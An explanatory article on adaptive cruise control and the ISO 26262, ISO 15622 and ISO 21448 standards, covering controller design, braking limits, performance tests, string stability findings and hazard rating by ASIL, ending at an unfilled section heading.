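# ISO 26262 and adaptive cruise control: what the standards require of software and how compliance is checked

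## What adaptive cruise control does and which standards apply to it

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver assistance system that holds a car at a speed the driver chooses and slows it when a slower vehicle is in front. Conventional cruise control only holds the set speed. ACC appeared on production cars in the 1990s, and many cars and heavy trucks now have it. Because ACC accelerates and brakes the car on its own, a mistake in its software can cause a crash, and several standards exist to keep that risk low. The main one, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 15622 sets out how ACC must behave, and ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a failure. All three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

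### From the sensor to the brakes

A car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) needs a sensor that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. According to Clemson University's *Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, the sensor may be a radar, a lidar (which uses infrared laser light) or a camera, with a range of up to 500 feet, about 150 metres. IEEE's *Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* explains that 77-gigahertz radar is now the industry standard because it has adequate range resolution and is relatively unaffected by rain and fog. Such a radar transmits a wave whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from a car 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds, when the transmitter is at a slightly higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies gives the distance, and the additional frequency shift caused by the other car's motion gives its relative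 speed.

Software links the echoes from one measurement to the next into tracks, each with a distance, a relative speed and a direction. It often adds camera data to tell a car in the same lane from a car in the next one. It then picks the track to follow. Bernsteiner (2016), in *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level*, compared ways of predicting the car's path for this purpose, using data from test drives with ordinary drivers. One way is to assume that the car will keep turning as sharply as it is now. The software lays a strip along the predicted path and takes the nearest object inside it, which Bernsteiner calls the in-path algorithm. At the entry to a bend, the predicted path is briefly wrong because it continues straight ahead. If the strip crosses a lorry in the neighbouring lane, the ACC may brake for the lorry although its own lane is free.

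The controller has two layers. The upper layer works out how hard the car should accelerate or brake. With no vehicle ahead it aims for the set speed. With one, it aims for a time gap, which is the clearance (the distance from the rear of the vehicle ahead to the front of the ACC vehicle) divided by the speed of the ACC vehicle. Drivers typically choose a gap between 1.5 and 3 seconds, by IEEE's account. At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a gap of 2 seconds means a clearance of 60 metres. A very simple controller of this kind adds up two errors:

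acceleration = k₁ × (clearance − time gap × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

This example uses invented but plausible values of 0.05 for k₁ and 0.4 for k₂. If the clearance is down to 50 metres and the vehicle ahead is 4 m/s slower, the sum is 0.05 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−4) = −2.1 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. Production controllers use more elaborate formulas, some of which predict the motion of the vehicle ahead over the next few seconds. The lower layer turns the result into commands for the engine, transmission and brakes, which travel over the car's internal data network. According to Clemson University, many systems brake at no more than 3 m/s². The driver can disengage the ACC at any time with the brake pedal or the ACC switch, and traction or stability control may also turn it off.

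Bernsteiner classes ACC as a comfort system, unlike automatic emergency braking, which exists to prevent collisions and often shares the same radar. But ACC can also improve safety. Bernsteiner cites Eichberger's analysis of 217 fatal accidents from 2003, in which a correctly working ACC would have prevented eight and made another eight less severe, about 6 percent of the total after statistical correction. The figure for emergency braking was about 21 percent.

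### Functional safety and the two kinds of fault

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 26262 does not cover electric shock, fire or toxic fumes unless a malfunction directly causes them. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the engineering software company Ansys, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves a good deal to judgement. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) suggested in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, that a precise definition would improve standards of this type.

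Hardware can fail at random, as when a transistor wears out or a solder joint cracks after years of good service. Nobody can tell when a given part will fail, but failures across many parts follow a probability distribution, so engineers can predict the rate with reasonable accuracy. They measure it in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. If the processor in an ACC system had a rate of 100 FIT, and a million cars each drove 300 hours a year, about 30 processors would fail each year (100 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁸).

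A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture, and it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, as ISO explains in the guideline, Part 10 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Some hardware faults are systematic too. Suppose a programmer has swapped the sign of the relative speed in the formula above. With the same numbers, the controller now computes 0.05 × (−10) + 0.4 × 4 = +1.1 m/s², and the car speeds up towards the vehicle ahead. Every car with that software version does the same under those conditions. A second processor running the same program does not protect against this fault, because both copies would behave in the same faulty way, as Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* points out.

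ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. In this example, the swapped sign is the fault, the wrong acceleration value is the error, and the car speeding up when it should brake is the failure. Whether anyone gets hurt still depends on the traffic and on whether the driver brakes in time.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes how people must specify, write and check the code, because no one can give a programming mistake a failure rate in FIT as they can for a transistor. The strictness of these requirements depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which comes from the hazard analysis and ranges from A (least strict) to D (most strict).

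### Where ISO 26262 comes from and how it is built

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. IEC 61508 is modelled on an industrial plant, where equipment has a control system and may also have a separate protection system or safety valve that acts when control fails. ISO argues in Part 10 of ISO 26262 that this separation is not always possible in a car, because safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the brake command that maintains the distance to the vehicle ahead can cause a rear-end collision if it is issued at the wrong moment.

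ISO 26262 also differs from IEC 61508 because of how cars are made. Engineers build and install a plant once, then validate its safety on site. A carmaker has to finish safety validation before series production starts, because any mistake still in the design would be repeated in every car. The radar, controller and brakes of an ACC may also come from different companies, so ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement, a document in which customer and supplier settle who does which safety work. IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for such an agreement.

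The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in November 2011 and applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in December 2018, covers all road vehicles except mopeds and has twelve parts instead of ten. It also added guidance on semiconductors, fault tolerance and model-based development, in which engineers draw the controller as a diagram before producing code.

| Part | Subject | Use in an ACC project |
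|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vocabulary | Definitions |
| 2 | Management of functional safety | Responsibilities, planning, assessment |
| 3 | Concept phase | Item definition, hazard analysis, safety goals |
| 4 | System level | Overall design, integration, safety validation |
| 5 | Hardware level | Electronics and their random failures |
| 6 | Software level | Software requirements, design, code, tests |
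| 7 | Production, operation, service and decommissioning | The car after development |
| 8 | Supporting processes | Supplier agreements, change control, trust in software tools |
| 9 | ASIL-oriented and safety-oriented analyses | Sharing a requirement between independent parts |
| 10 | Guidelines on ISO 26262 | Explanation only |
| 11 | Guidelines for semiconductors | Explanation for chips |
| 12 | Adaptation for motorcycles | None for a car |

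Parts 3 to 7 follow a V shape. On the left arm, engineers work from the whole car down to the details. They analyse what a malfunctioning ACC could do on the road, design the sensor, controller and brake interface as one system, and then split the work into hardware and software. Programmers write the code at the bottom of the V. On the right arm, the team assembles the parts and tests each level against the corresponding requirements on the left: first single functions, then the complete software, then the controller with its radar and brakes, and finally the whole car.

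In ISO 26262, the item is the system or group of systems to which a company applies the standard, viewed as a function of the whole vehicle. The item is the input to the V. A system, as the standard uses the word, connects at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. Because ACC uses the same brakes as the pedal, the team must decide whether the brake system is part of the item or outside it, with an agreed interface between the two.

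Verification checks whether a product of development meets its requirements. For example, if a software requirement caps the braking command at 3 m/s², engineers can verify it by feeding the controller extreme inputs and reading the output. Safety validation is done on the vehicle and checks whether the safety goals, the top-level safety requirements, are sufficient and whether the car achieves them. Validation could fail even if the software passed every test of the braking cap, for instance because drivers on a test track could not cope with unwarranted braking of even 3 m/s².

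### How the standards divide the work

Van Eikema Hommes distinguishes process standards, which prescribe how to develop a product, from performance standards, which specify what the finished product must achieve. ISO 26262 is a process standard. It does not specify how well an ACC must follow traffic. In the scope of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), ISO gave adaptive cruise control as an example of a system whose normal performance other standards cover. The swapped sign, which makes the car accelerate when the designers intended it to brake, is a typical case for ISO 26262.

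ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018), is the performance standard for ACC. Its topics include detection range, telling one vehicle from another, following in curves, the driver's controls and the brake lights. An ACC whose radar has too narrow a view to track the vehicle ahead through a bend can fail the standard's curve requirement even if every component works as designed. In that case, there is no malfunction for ISO 26262 to address.

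An ACC can satisfy both ISO 26262 and ISO 15622 and still be dangerous. Under ISO 15622, an ACC that works down to standstill will try to stop behind a vehicle it has already been tracking, but according to ISO's summary, the system "is not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects". At 30 m/s, a car braking at 3 m/s² needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop, which is the sensor's full range. A car with no fault can therefore drive towards the back of a traffic jam while its driver waits for it to brake. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

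The border between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is less sharp than these examples suggest. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour relative to the design intent, and Van Eikema Hommes objected that such a definition may miss accidents in which systems interact unsafely even though each works as its designers intended. That study predates ISO 21448, which answers part of the objection. But under a note in the ISO 26262 vocabulary, which Ansys reproduces, a failure can also result from an incorrect specification. If a specification omits motorcycles by oversight and the ACC ignores one, a safety team could plausibly file the problem under either standard, and in practice it matters only that the team files it under one of them.

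Two other standards are also relevant. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity threats, such as an attacker forging brake commands on the car's data network. Automotive SPICE is a scheme for rating the quality of a company's development processes. Version 4.0, from November 2023, added processes for machine learning, according to Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*.

### Legal force and the coming third edition

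ISO standards are voluntary. In the United States, the binding rules for cars are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. ISO 26262 becomes binding when a contract or law requires it. For example, a carmaker can write it into the agreement with the supplier of the ACC controller. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) reports on three Chinese national standards that are legally mandatory, including one for combined driver assistance systems, which steer as well as control speed. All three refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262, and make a review of the functional safety documents a condition of market access, alongside track and road tests. Previously, only recommended standards and industry custom called for such documents.

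ISO is revising ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, but the 2018 edition remains in force. Work on the new Part 6, which covers software, began on 21 October 2024, according to the German standards body's project entry. The comment period on the second working drafts of Parts 1, 8 and 10 closed on 3 March 2026. A committee's experts circulate working drafts among themselves well before national bodies vote on a public draft.

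In mid-2026 Omnex, a training and consulting firm, expected another draft of the third edition of ISO 26262 in the last quarter of 2026, the public draft at the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. This is one firm's forecast, and earlier forecasts for this edition have slipped. In January 2024, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing and certification company UL, put the release in 2027. Omnex also reported that the software part had drawn the most comments, around 300. ISO 15622 is further along. ISO has sent its members a draft fourth edition for enquiry, and it will replace the 2018 version.

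## How an adaptive cruise control must behave under ISO 15622

ISO published the first edition of ISO 15622 in 2002. In 2009 it added a separate standard, ISO 22179, for systems that work down to standstill. The third edition of ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), merged the two standards. This edition leaves the choice of sensor and control formula to the manufacturer, and covers ACC on motorways and similar roads where pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles are prohibited.

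### Classes of system and operating states

A full speed range system (FSRA) follows the vehicle ahead down to standstill. A limited speed range system (LSRA) does so only above a minimum speed, v_low. LSRA has separate types for cars with and without a clutch pedal, because the brakes can work against the engine's idle control if the driver leaves the clutch engaged. The manufacturer must warn the driver of this conflict clearly and early. All types must be able to apply the brakes. The second edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2010), still allowed two types without brake control.

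In the off state, the driver cannot activate the ACC directly. In stand-by, the ACC is ready but controls nothing. In the active state, it controls the car's speed. An FSRA system also has a hold state for standstill.

An FSRA system can go through all of these states in a short drive. The driver switches the ACC on, which puts it in stand-by, then sets a speed of 30 m/s and activates it. With a clear road, the ACC is in speed control. When it catches up with a vehicle doing 25 m/s, it automatically changes to following control. The ACC must keep either the set speed or the clearance, whichever results in the lower speed, so if the vehicle ahead later accelerates to 35 m/s, the ACC vehicle goes no faster than 30 m/s. When the traffic stops, the ACC vehicle stops, enters the hold state within 3 seconds and keeps its brakes applied.

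In the same queue, however, an LSRA system must not accelerate the car once its speed falls below v_low. It may then drop back to stand-by and leave the rest of the braking to the driver. The driver cannot activate it again until the car is back above v_low.

Under ISO 22179, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2009), a car could leave the hold state and move off only at the driver's request. The 2018 edition of ISO 15622 lifted the ban on automatic starts, although its scope still describes a driver asking the system to resume.

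### Time gap and clearance

The shortest time gap that the driver can select, τ_min, must be at least 0.8 seconds. At speeds above 8 m/s, the ACC must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. In steady following, the minimum clearance is

minimum clearance = MAX(c_min, τ_min × v)

where v is the speed of the ACC vehicle and c_min is a fixed distance that applies at all speeds. The larger of the two values counts. The table gives the result for a car whose shortest setting is 0.8 seconds and for one whose shortest setting is 1.5 seconds.

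| Speed of the ACC vehicle | τ_min = 0.8 s | τ_min = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 16 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 24 m | 45 m |

The fixed distance, c_min, matters only at very low speeds. At standstill, τ_min × v is zero, so without c_min the bumpers could touch. ISO 22179 required c_min to be at least 2 metres. With that value and a time gap of 0.8 seconds, c_min sets the minimum clearance below 2.5 m/s.

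ISO 22179 also required a minimum time gap of 1 second, whereas the 2018 edition of ISO 15622, which absorbed it, requires 0.8 seconds. In the foreword to that edition, ISO describes the changes to the absorbed requirements as minor, but this one reduces the minimum clearance of an FSRA system at 30 m/s from 30 metres to 24.

The formula applies only in a steady state. When the vehicle ahead brakes or another car pulls in, the clearance may temporarily fall below the minimum, and the ACC must then restore it. The clause sets no limit on how far the clearance may fall or for how long. The formula is clear enough to program directly, and *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) used it in a specification for language models. However, an ACC that satisfies the formula can still hit a vehicle that brakes hard.

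### Limits on braking and acceleration

ISO 15622 limits how hard an ACC may brake and accelerate, and how quickly the braking may build up (the negative jerk, in metres per second cubed). All three limits are stricter at high speed.

| Limit | Below 5 m/s (18 km/h) | Above 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Negative jerk | 5 m/s³ | 2.5 m/s³ |
| Acceleration | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

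*Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes the figures for deceleration and jerk from ISO 22179. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the same deceleration range under ISO 15622, along with the acceleration range. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) cites the 2018 edition for the high-speed limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration, 3.5 m/s² for deceleration and 2.5 m/s³ for jerk. The limits change gradually between 5 and 20 m/s. If the deceleration limit falls linearly with speed, it is 4.5 m/s² at 10 m/s. The deceleration limit applies to an average over two seconds, so a brief peak may exceed it.

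A car can brake much harder than this. Nalic and colleagues put drivers' ordinary braking at up to 3.5 m/s² and emergency braking between 3.5 and 8.5 m/s². The ACC limit at motorway speed is therefore at the top of the ordinary range. ISO's stated goal for ACC is to relieve the driver "in a convenient manner", and harder braking is left to the driver or to automatic emergency braking.

The cap also makes mistakes less dangerous. If an ACC brakes by mistake for a lorry in the next lane, it surprises its own driver and the one behind, and both can cope with 3.5 m/s² more easily than with 8 m/s². Harder braking makes more sense at low speed, because queues leave little room and the people inside feel the force only briefly. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 5 m/s stops in one second.

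At high speed, the jerk limit of 2.5 m/s³ means that braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 3.5 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s covers about 41 metres in that time.

### Driver override, brake lights and failures

The rules on override go back to the early editions. Under ISO's *Transport information and control systems* (2002), braking by the driver deactivates the ACC, at least when the driver demands more braking than the ACC does. The ACC may lengthen the time gap on its own, for example in bad weather, but may not go below the driver's setting. The display must show whether the ACC is active and what speed the driver has set. If a car also has conventional cruise control, the display must show which one is active, and the car must not switch between them automatically. A driver who mistook conventional cruise control for ACC would expect the car to brake when it would not.

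The standard also has a clause on brake lights, because drivers behind need to know when the ACC is braking. In the 2010 edition, this clause applied only to the ACC types with brake control. All types now have brake control, so the clause applies to every ACC.

The required reaction to a failure depends on what has failed. If the engine, the gearbox or the ACC controller develops a fault, the ACC disengages. If the distance sensor fails while the ACC is braking, the early text of ISO 15622 requires the ACC to stop controlling the engine but to continue the same braking strategy as before the fault, at least while the car is faster than v_low. The ACC switches off as soon as the driver touches the brake or accelerator pedal or turns it off. If the brakes released at the moment of the fault, the car would run on towards the vehicle ahead before the driver understood what had happened. Software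 that switches the ACC off on any error would therefore not comply. The ACC must also show the driver a standard symbol indicating that it is unavailable because of a failure.

### Stationary and slow-moving objects

Besides stationary objects, the 2018 edition exempts slow-moving ones, which it defines as anything travelling in the car's direction at less than 1 m/s or 10 percent of the car's own speed, whichever is greater. For a car at 30 m/s the threshold is 3 m/s, so a tractor moving at 10 km/h is exempt. If the manufacturer uses this exemption, the owner's manual must at least mention it, but no warning in the car is required.

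An FSRA system must try to stop behind a vehicle it has already been tracking, because the sensor has detected that vehicle moving and the software can treat it as traffic on the road ahead. An object that has been stationary since it was first detected could be a stopped car, but it could also be a sign, a bridge or a metal plate in the road. Radar receives echoes from all of these and measures height poorly, so an ACC that braked for every such echo would often brake on an empty road.

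The cap on braking is another reason. Bernsteiner simulated cars approaching a stationary target in bends, using the deceleration limits of ISO 22179 and the field of view of a production radar. The target came into the radar's view early enough for the car to stop 2 metres short of it only at speeds up to 80 km/h. In a parallel series under ISO 15622, with a target moving at 7 m/s, the target came into view in time at speeds up to 150 km/h. That radar dates from around 2010, and newer sensors have a longer range. Many current cars brake for stationary vehicles, but ISO 15622 does not require them to.

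### The four performance tests

The stop test applies only to FSRA systems. The ACC vehicle follows another car at a steady speed of no more than 10 m/s until that car brakes gently to a standstill. The ACC vehicle passes the test if it stops behind the other car. In ISO 22179 the car in front brakes at 2.5 m/s², which brings it to rest from 10 m/s in 4 seconds and 20 metres. This deceleration is well below the limit for the ACC at this speed. A car can therefore pass the test without ever stopping from motorway speed behind braking traffic.

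The target acquisition test checks the range of the sensor. Test engineers use standard targets, which reflect radar or infrared light with a specified strength, so that the result does not depend on the shape of a particular car. The sensor must cover the distance

d_max = τ_max × v_set_max

that is, the longest time gap at the highest speed the driver can set. With 2.2 seconds and 40 m/s (144 km/h), d_max is 88 metres. ISO 22179 divides the space in front of an FSRA car into zones. Up to 2 metres, the sensor need not detect anything. From 2 to 4 metres it must detect a vehicle but need not measure the distance. From 4 metres to d_max it must do both, across at least the width of the ACC vehicle.

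The target discrimination test checks whether the ACC responds to the car in its own lane rather than one in the next lane. In the early editions, two cars of the same model drive side by side at 24 m/s, 3.5 metres apart, and the ACC vehicle follows one of them with its set speed above 27 m/s. The car it is following then accelerates to 27 m/s. The ACC vehicle passes if it keeps following that car and overtakes the one in the neighbouring lane. If the ACC had locked on to the wrong car, the vehicle would stay behind at 24 m/s.

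The curve test checks whether the ACC can follow a vehicle through a bend of constant radius, even at its longest time gap. The speed follows from the lateral acceleration that drivers accept in bends:

v_circle = √(lateral acceleration × radius)

The older standards classed ACC systems by how tight a bend they could manage. The 2018 edition removed these classes, but they still show what a sensor must be able to do on a bend. On a curve, the vehicle ahead is to one side of straight ahead, by an angle equal to the distance along the curve divided by twice the radius. The last column gives this angle for a time gap of 2.2 seconds.

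| Class (ISO 22179) | Radius | Lateral acceleration | Speed | Angle to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 500 m | 2.0 m/s² | 31.6 m/s | 4.0° |
| III | 250 m | 2.3 m/s² | 24.0 m/s | 6.0° |
| IV | 125 m | 2.3 m/s² | 17.0 m/s | 8.5° |

A radar that sees only 5 degrees to each side would therefore lose the vehicle ahead in a class III bend.

### What the tests leave out

The four tests take place in orderly conditions. The curve requirement covers steady driving at a constant radius, but the in-path algorithm that Bernsteiner describes goes wrong as the car enters the bend. None of the tests has a car cutting in sharply. Nalic and colleagues simulated 5,000 kilometres of motorway driving by a car with ACC and automatic lane changing, then repeated the run while making surrounding vehicles brake or cut in. The number of very critical situations rose from 298 to 2,157. The manoeuvres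 were designed to provoke such situations, so these figures do not predict how often they occur on real roads.

The tests also involve only one ACC vehicle at a time. When several follow each other, it matters whether the line is string stable, meaning that a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car. In a string unstable line, the change grows, so light braking at the front can cause a traffic jam further back.

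The simple controller from the previous section shows where this comes from. It adds k₁ times the error in clearance to k₂ times the difference in speed. Suppose the speed of the vehicle ahead rises and falls slightly, ω radians per second. If T is the time gap, the speed of the ACC vehicle rises and falls as well, and the square of the ratio between the two swings is

(k₁² + k₂²ω²) ÷ ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

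The line is string stable if this never exceeds 1, whatever the value of ω. Subtracting the numerator from the denominator and simplifying gives the condition

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.4 and T = 2 seconds, the left side is 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8, so the example controller, which seemed reasonable for a single car, is slightly unstable in a line of cars. Raising k₂ to 0.5 brings the sum to 2.2, which fixes the problem in theory. Sensor delays make the condition stricter.

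Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, measured this on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in which each car followed a lead car through a series of speed changes, then fitted the same kind of formula with a standstill distance and a sensor delay added. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, far short of 2.

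They then put seven cars of one model in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph (22.4 m/s), with the ACC at its shortest setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each car braked more than the one in front, by about 23 percent on average, and the last one slowed by 25 mph. That was below the ACC's minimum operating speed, so it handed control back to the driver. The simulation using the fitted formula had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so the formula, if anything, understated the instability.

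These cars met the time gap rule. At 30 m/s, the fitted values give shortest time gaps of about 0.95 to 1.3 seconds, above the required minimum of 0.8. ISO 15622 also permits the hand-over to the driver in the last car, because an LSRA system may drop to stand-by below v_low. But that driver had to take over during the hardest braking in the line.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found the ACC of a 2015 electric car string unstable too, but some disturbances still faded in simulated lines of moderate length. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) notes that the usual proof of stability assumes unlimited acceleration and braking, so it does not guarantee stability in a car that has limits on both. *Robustness analysis of car-following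 models for full speed range ACC systems* warns that limits such as those in ISO 15622, which make a single car comfortable, may themselves cause instability or even collisions in the models.

Human drivers may damp changes of speed better than ACC does. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, analysed an experiment with 25 human-driven cars in a line, in which small changes of speed died away. A simulated line of ACC cars, following a lead car at about 39 km/h, produced six waves of slow traffic. In their simulations, fuel consumption was 2.7 to 5 times as high with ACC. They attribute the difference to spacing, because people leave disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds, while data from 22 production ACC systems show a nearly constant time gap. The study adds more evidence about people than about ACC, because it compares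 real drivers with a model of ACC. They used a model because no large dataset of ACC cars in ordinary traffic exists, and took its parameter values from the work of Gunter and colleagues.

A requirement for string stability would be simple to test with the method Gunter and colleagues used, which needs a second car and a long straight road. It would probably force manufacturers to choose longer time gaps or stronger reactions to differences in speed, and drivers might not like either change.

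### The fourth edition

ISO put a draft fourth edition, *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), to a twelve-week ballot from 12 May to 4 August 2026. The public in Germany could comment on it until the ballot closed. Under ISO's rules, the draft needs approval from at least 75 percent of the voting national bodies to become an International Standard. Until then, the 2018 edition has the status "International Standard to be revised". The draft's scope repeats the 2018 edition's word for word, including the exemption for stationary and slow-moving objects.

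## How hazards are rated and safety goals set

Every ASIL comes from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a step in Part 3 of ISO 26262 that a team carries out before anyone has chosen a radar or written code. The team defines the item, lists the ways it could malfunction, considers the effects in different driving situations, rates the risk and writes safety goals. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) report that carmakers seldom publish their ratings, for reasons of competition and liability. Their study for the US Federal Transit Administration, *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, applies the whole process to ACC and eight other categories of driver assistance, though on a 40-foot city bus.

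### From the item to its malfunctions

The item definition sets out what the ACC does, where its boundary lies and which other systems it exchanges signals with. Becker and colleagues gave the ACC six functions: activate when the driver asks, detect vehicles ahead, accelerate and brake to keep the distance, stop and restart the bus, detect faults and warn the driver, and ask the driver to take over. They did not specify a sensor type, so that the results would apply to different designs. They also assumed that the brake pedal still works when the ACC fails, which greatly affects the ratings.

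Under ISO 26262, the team chooses how to find malfunctions. A common method is the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which the team combines each function with a short list of guidewords and works out what the vehicle would do. Becker and colleagues took seven guidewords from SAE J2980, a guideline on ASIL ratings from the engineering society SAE International. The table applies them to the function "request braking".

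| Guideword | Malfunction | Hazard for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | No request although the clearance is shrinking | Loss of braking |
| More than intended | Request for 8 m/s² where 2 m/s² would do | Excessive braking |
| Less than intended | Request for 1 m/s² where the situation calls for 3 m/s² | Insufficient braking |
| Intermittent | Request keeps dropping out | Insufficient braking |
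| Incorrect direction | Request to accelerate, as with the swapped sign | Excessive propulsion |
| When not requested | Request on an empty road | Excessive braking |
| Locked or stuck | Request continues after the vehicle ahead has pulled away | Excessive braking |

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that a controller issues. The team looks for circumstances in which a command, or the lack of one, is unsafe. For the braking command, Becker and colleagues considered whether the clearance and the speed were each above, at or below the driver's setting, which gives nine combinations. In the original form of STPA, the team checks each combination for four problems: the command is missing, it comes when it should not, it comes too early or too late, or it ends too soon or lasts too long. Becker and colleagues used six guidewords instead, which gives 54 cases for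 this one command.

In one of these cases, the clearance is too short and the ACC rightly brakes, but too hard. Becker and colleagues listed as possible causes a wrong reading of the bus's own speed, a braking profile too abrupt for unsecured passengers, and a misjudged distance to the vehicle ahead. The simple controller from the first section shows how a misjudged distance leads to braking. At 30 m/s, with a time gap of 2 seconds, a clearance of 60 metres and no difference in speed, it does not brake. If the perception software wrongly reports a clearance of 10 metres, the controller computes 0.05 × (10 − 60) = −2.5 m/s² and brakes unnecessarily.

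STPA is good at finding commands that are normally correct but dangerous in particular circumstances. When the vehicle ahead moves off, a bus with ACC should follow it, unless a passenger is stepping through the door. Becker and colleagues therefore included the door's state when they analyzed the propulsion command. They also included the wheelchair lift and the height of the bus, which can kneel at a stop. The command has 72 combinations of circumstances (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2), or 432 cases with six guidewords. They warn that too many circumstances make the analysis unmanageable.

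For ACC, the study found 29 malfunctions with HAZOP and 70 unsafe commands with STPA, along with 83 possible causes. The totals for all nine categories were 235 malfunctions, 476 unsafe commands and 694 causes. These reduced to only 18 vehicle-level hazards because a hazard at this level describes what the vehicle does, not why. For example, a swapped sign and a misjudged distance can both cause excessive propulsion. Ten of the 18 hazards apply to ACC.

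### Severity, exposure and controllability

Before rating a hazard, the team combines it with driving situations, because the danger depends on both. Excessive propulsion, for example, is less dangerous on an open road than at a junction full of pedestrians. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event, and the team rates every event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
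|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low: less than once a year for most drivers | Simply controllable: at least 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: a few times a year for most drivers | Normally controllable: 90 to 99% |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: once a month or more often | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% |
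| 4 | – | High: almost every drive | – |

*Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021), which studies lorries that follow each other closely under electronic control, reproduces the standard's detailed criteria. Severity is based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors grade injuries from 0 to 6. An event is rated S3 if the probability of a grade 5 or 6 injury is more than 10 percent, and S2 if the same is true of grades 3 to 6. For example, a rear-end or frontal collision between two cars is S1 at very low speed, S2 at low speed and S3 at medium speed.

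Exposure describes how often the car is in the situation, not how often the ACC fails, because the team assumes that the malfunction has occurred. Braking and accelerating are E4, a wet road is E3, and snow or ice is E2. Teams can look up the exposure class for many situations in tables such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry.

Controllability covers everyone who could prevent the harm, including a driver in another car. A higher number means the event is harder to control. The standard's examples include a radio that suddenly becomes louder (C0), failure of the anti-lock brakes during emergency braking (C2), and failure of the brakes themselves (C3).

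The three classes together give the ASIL.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

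Schildbach (2018) describes a shortcut in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. A zero in any class gives QM. Otherwise, the sum of the three numbers determines the rating. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and any lower sum gives QM.

Adding the classes makes sense if each step multiplies the risk by a similar factor. For controllability the factor is about ten, since at most 1 percent of people fail to avoid harm in C1 and at most 10 percent in C2. The steps in exposure are less regular, and ISO 26262 does not derive its table from such a calculation. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Management Core* that the standard sets no explicit limit for acceptable risk and does not quantify how far the measures for each ASIL must reduce it. Engineers can therefore use an ASIL C rating to find which requirements to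 follow, but not to estimate how likely an accident is.

### Three hazardous events

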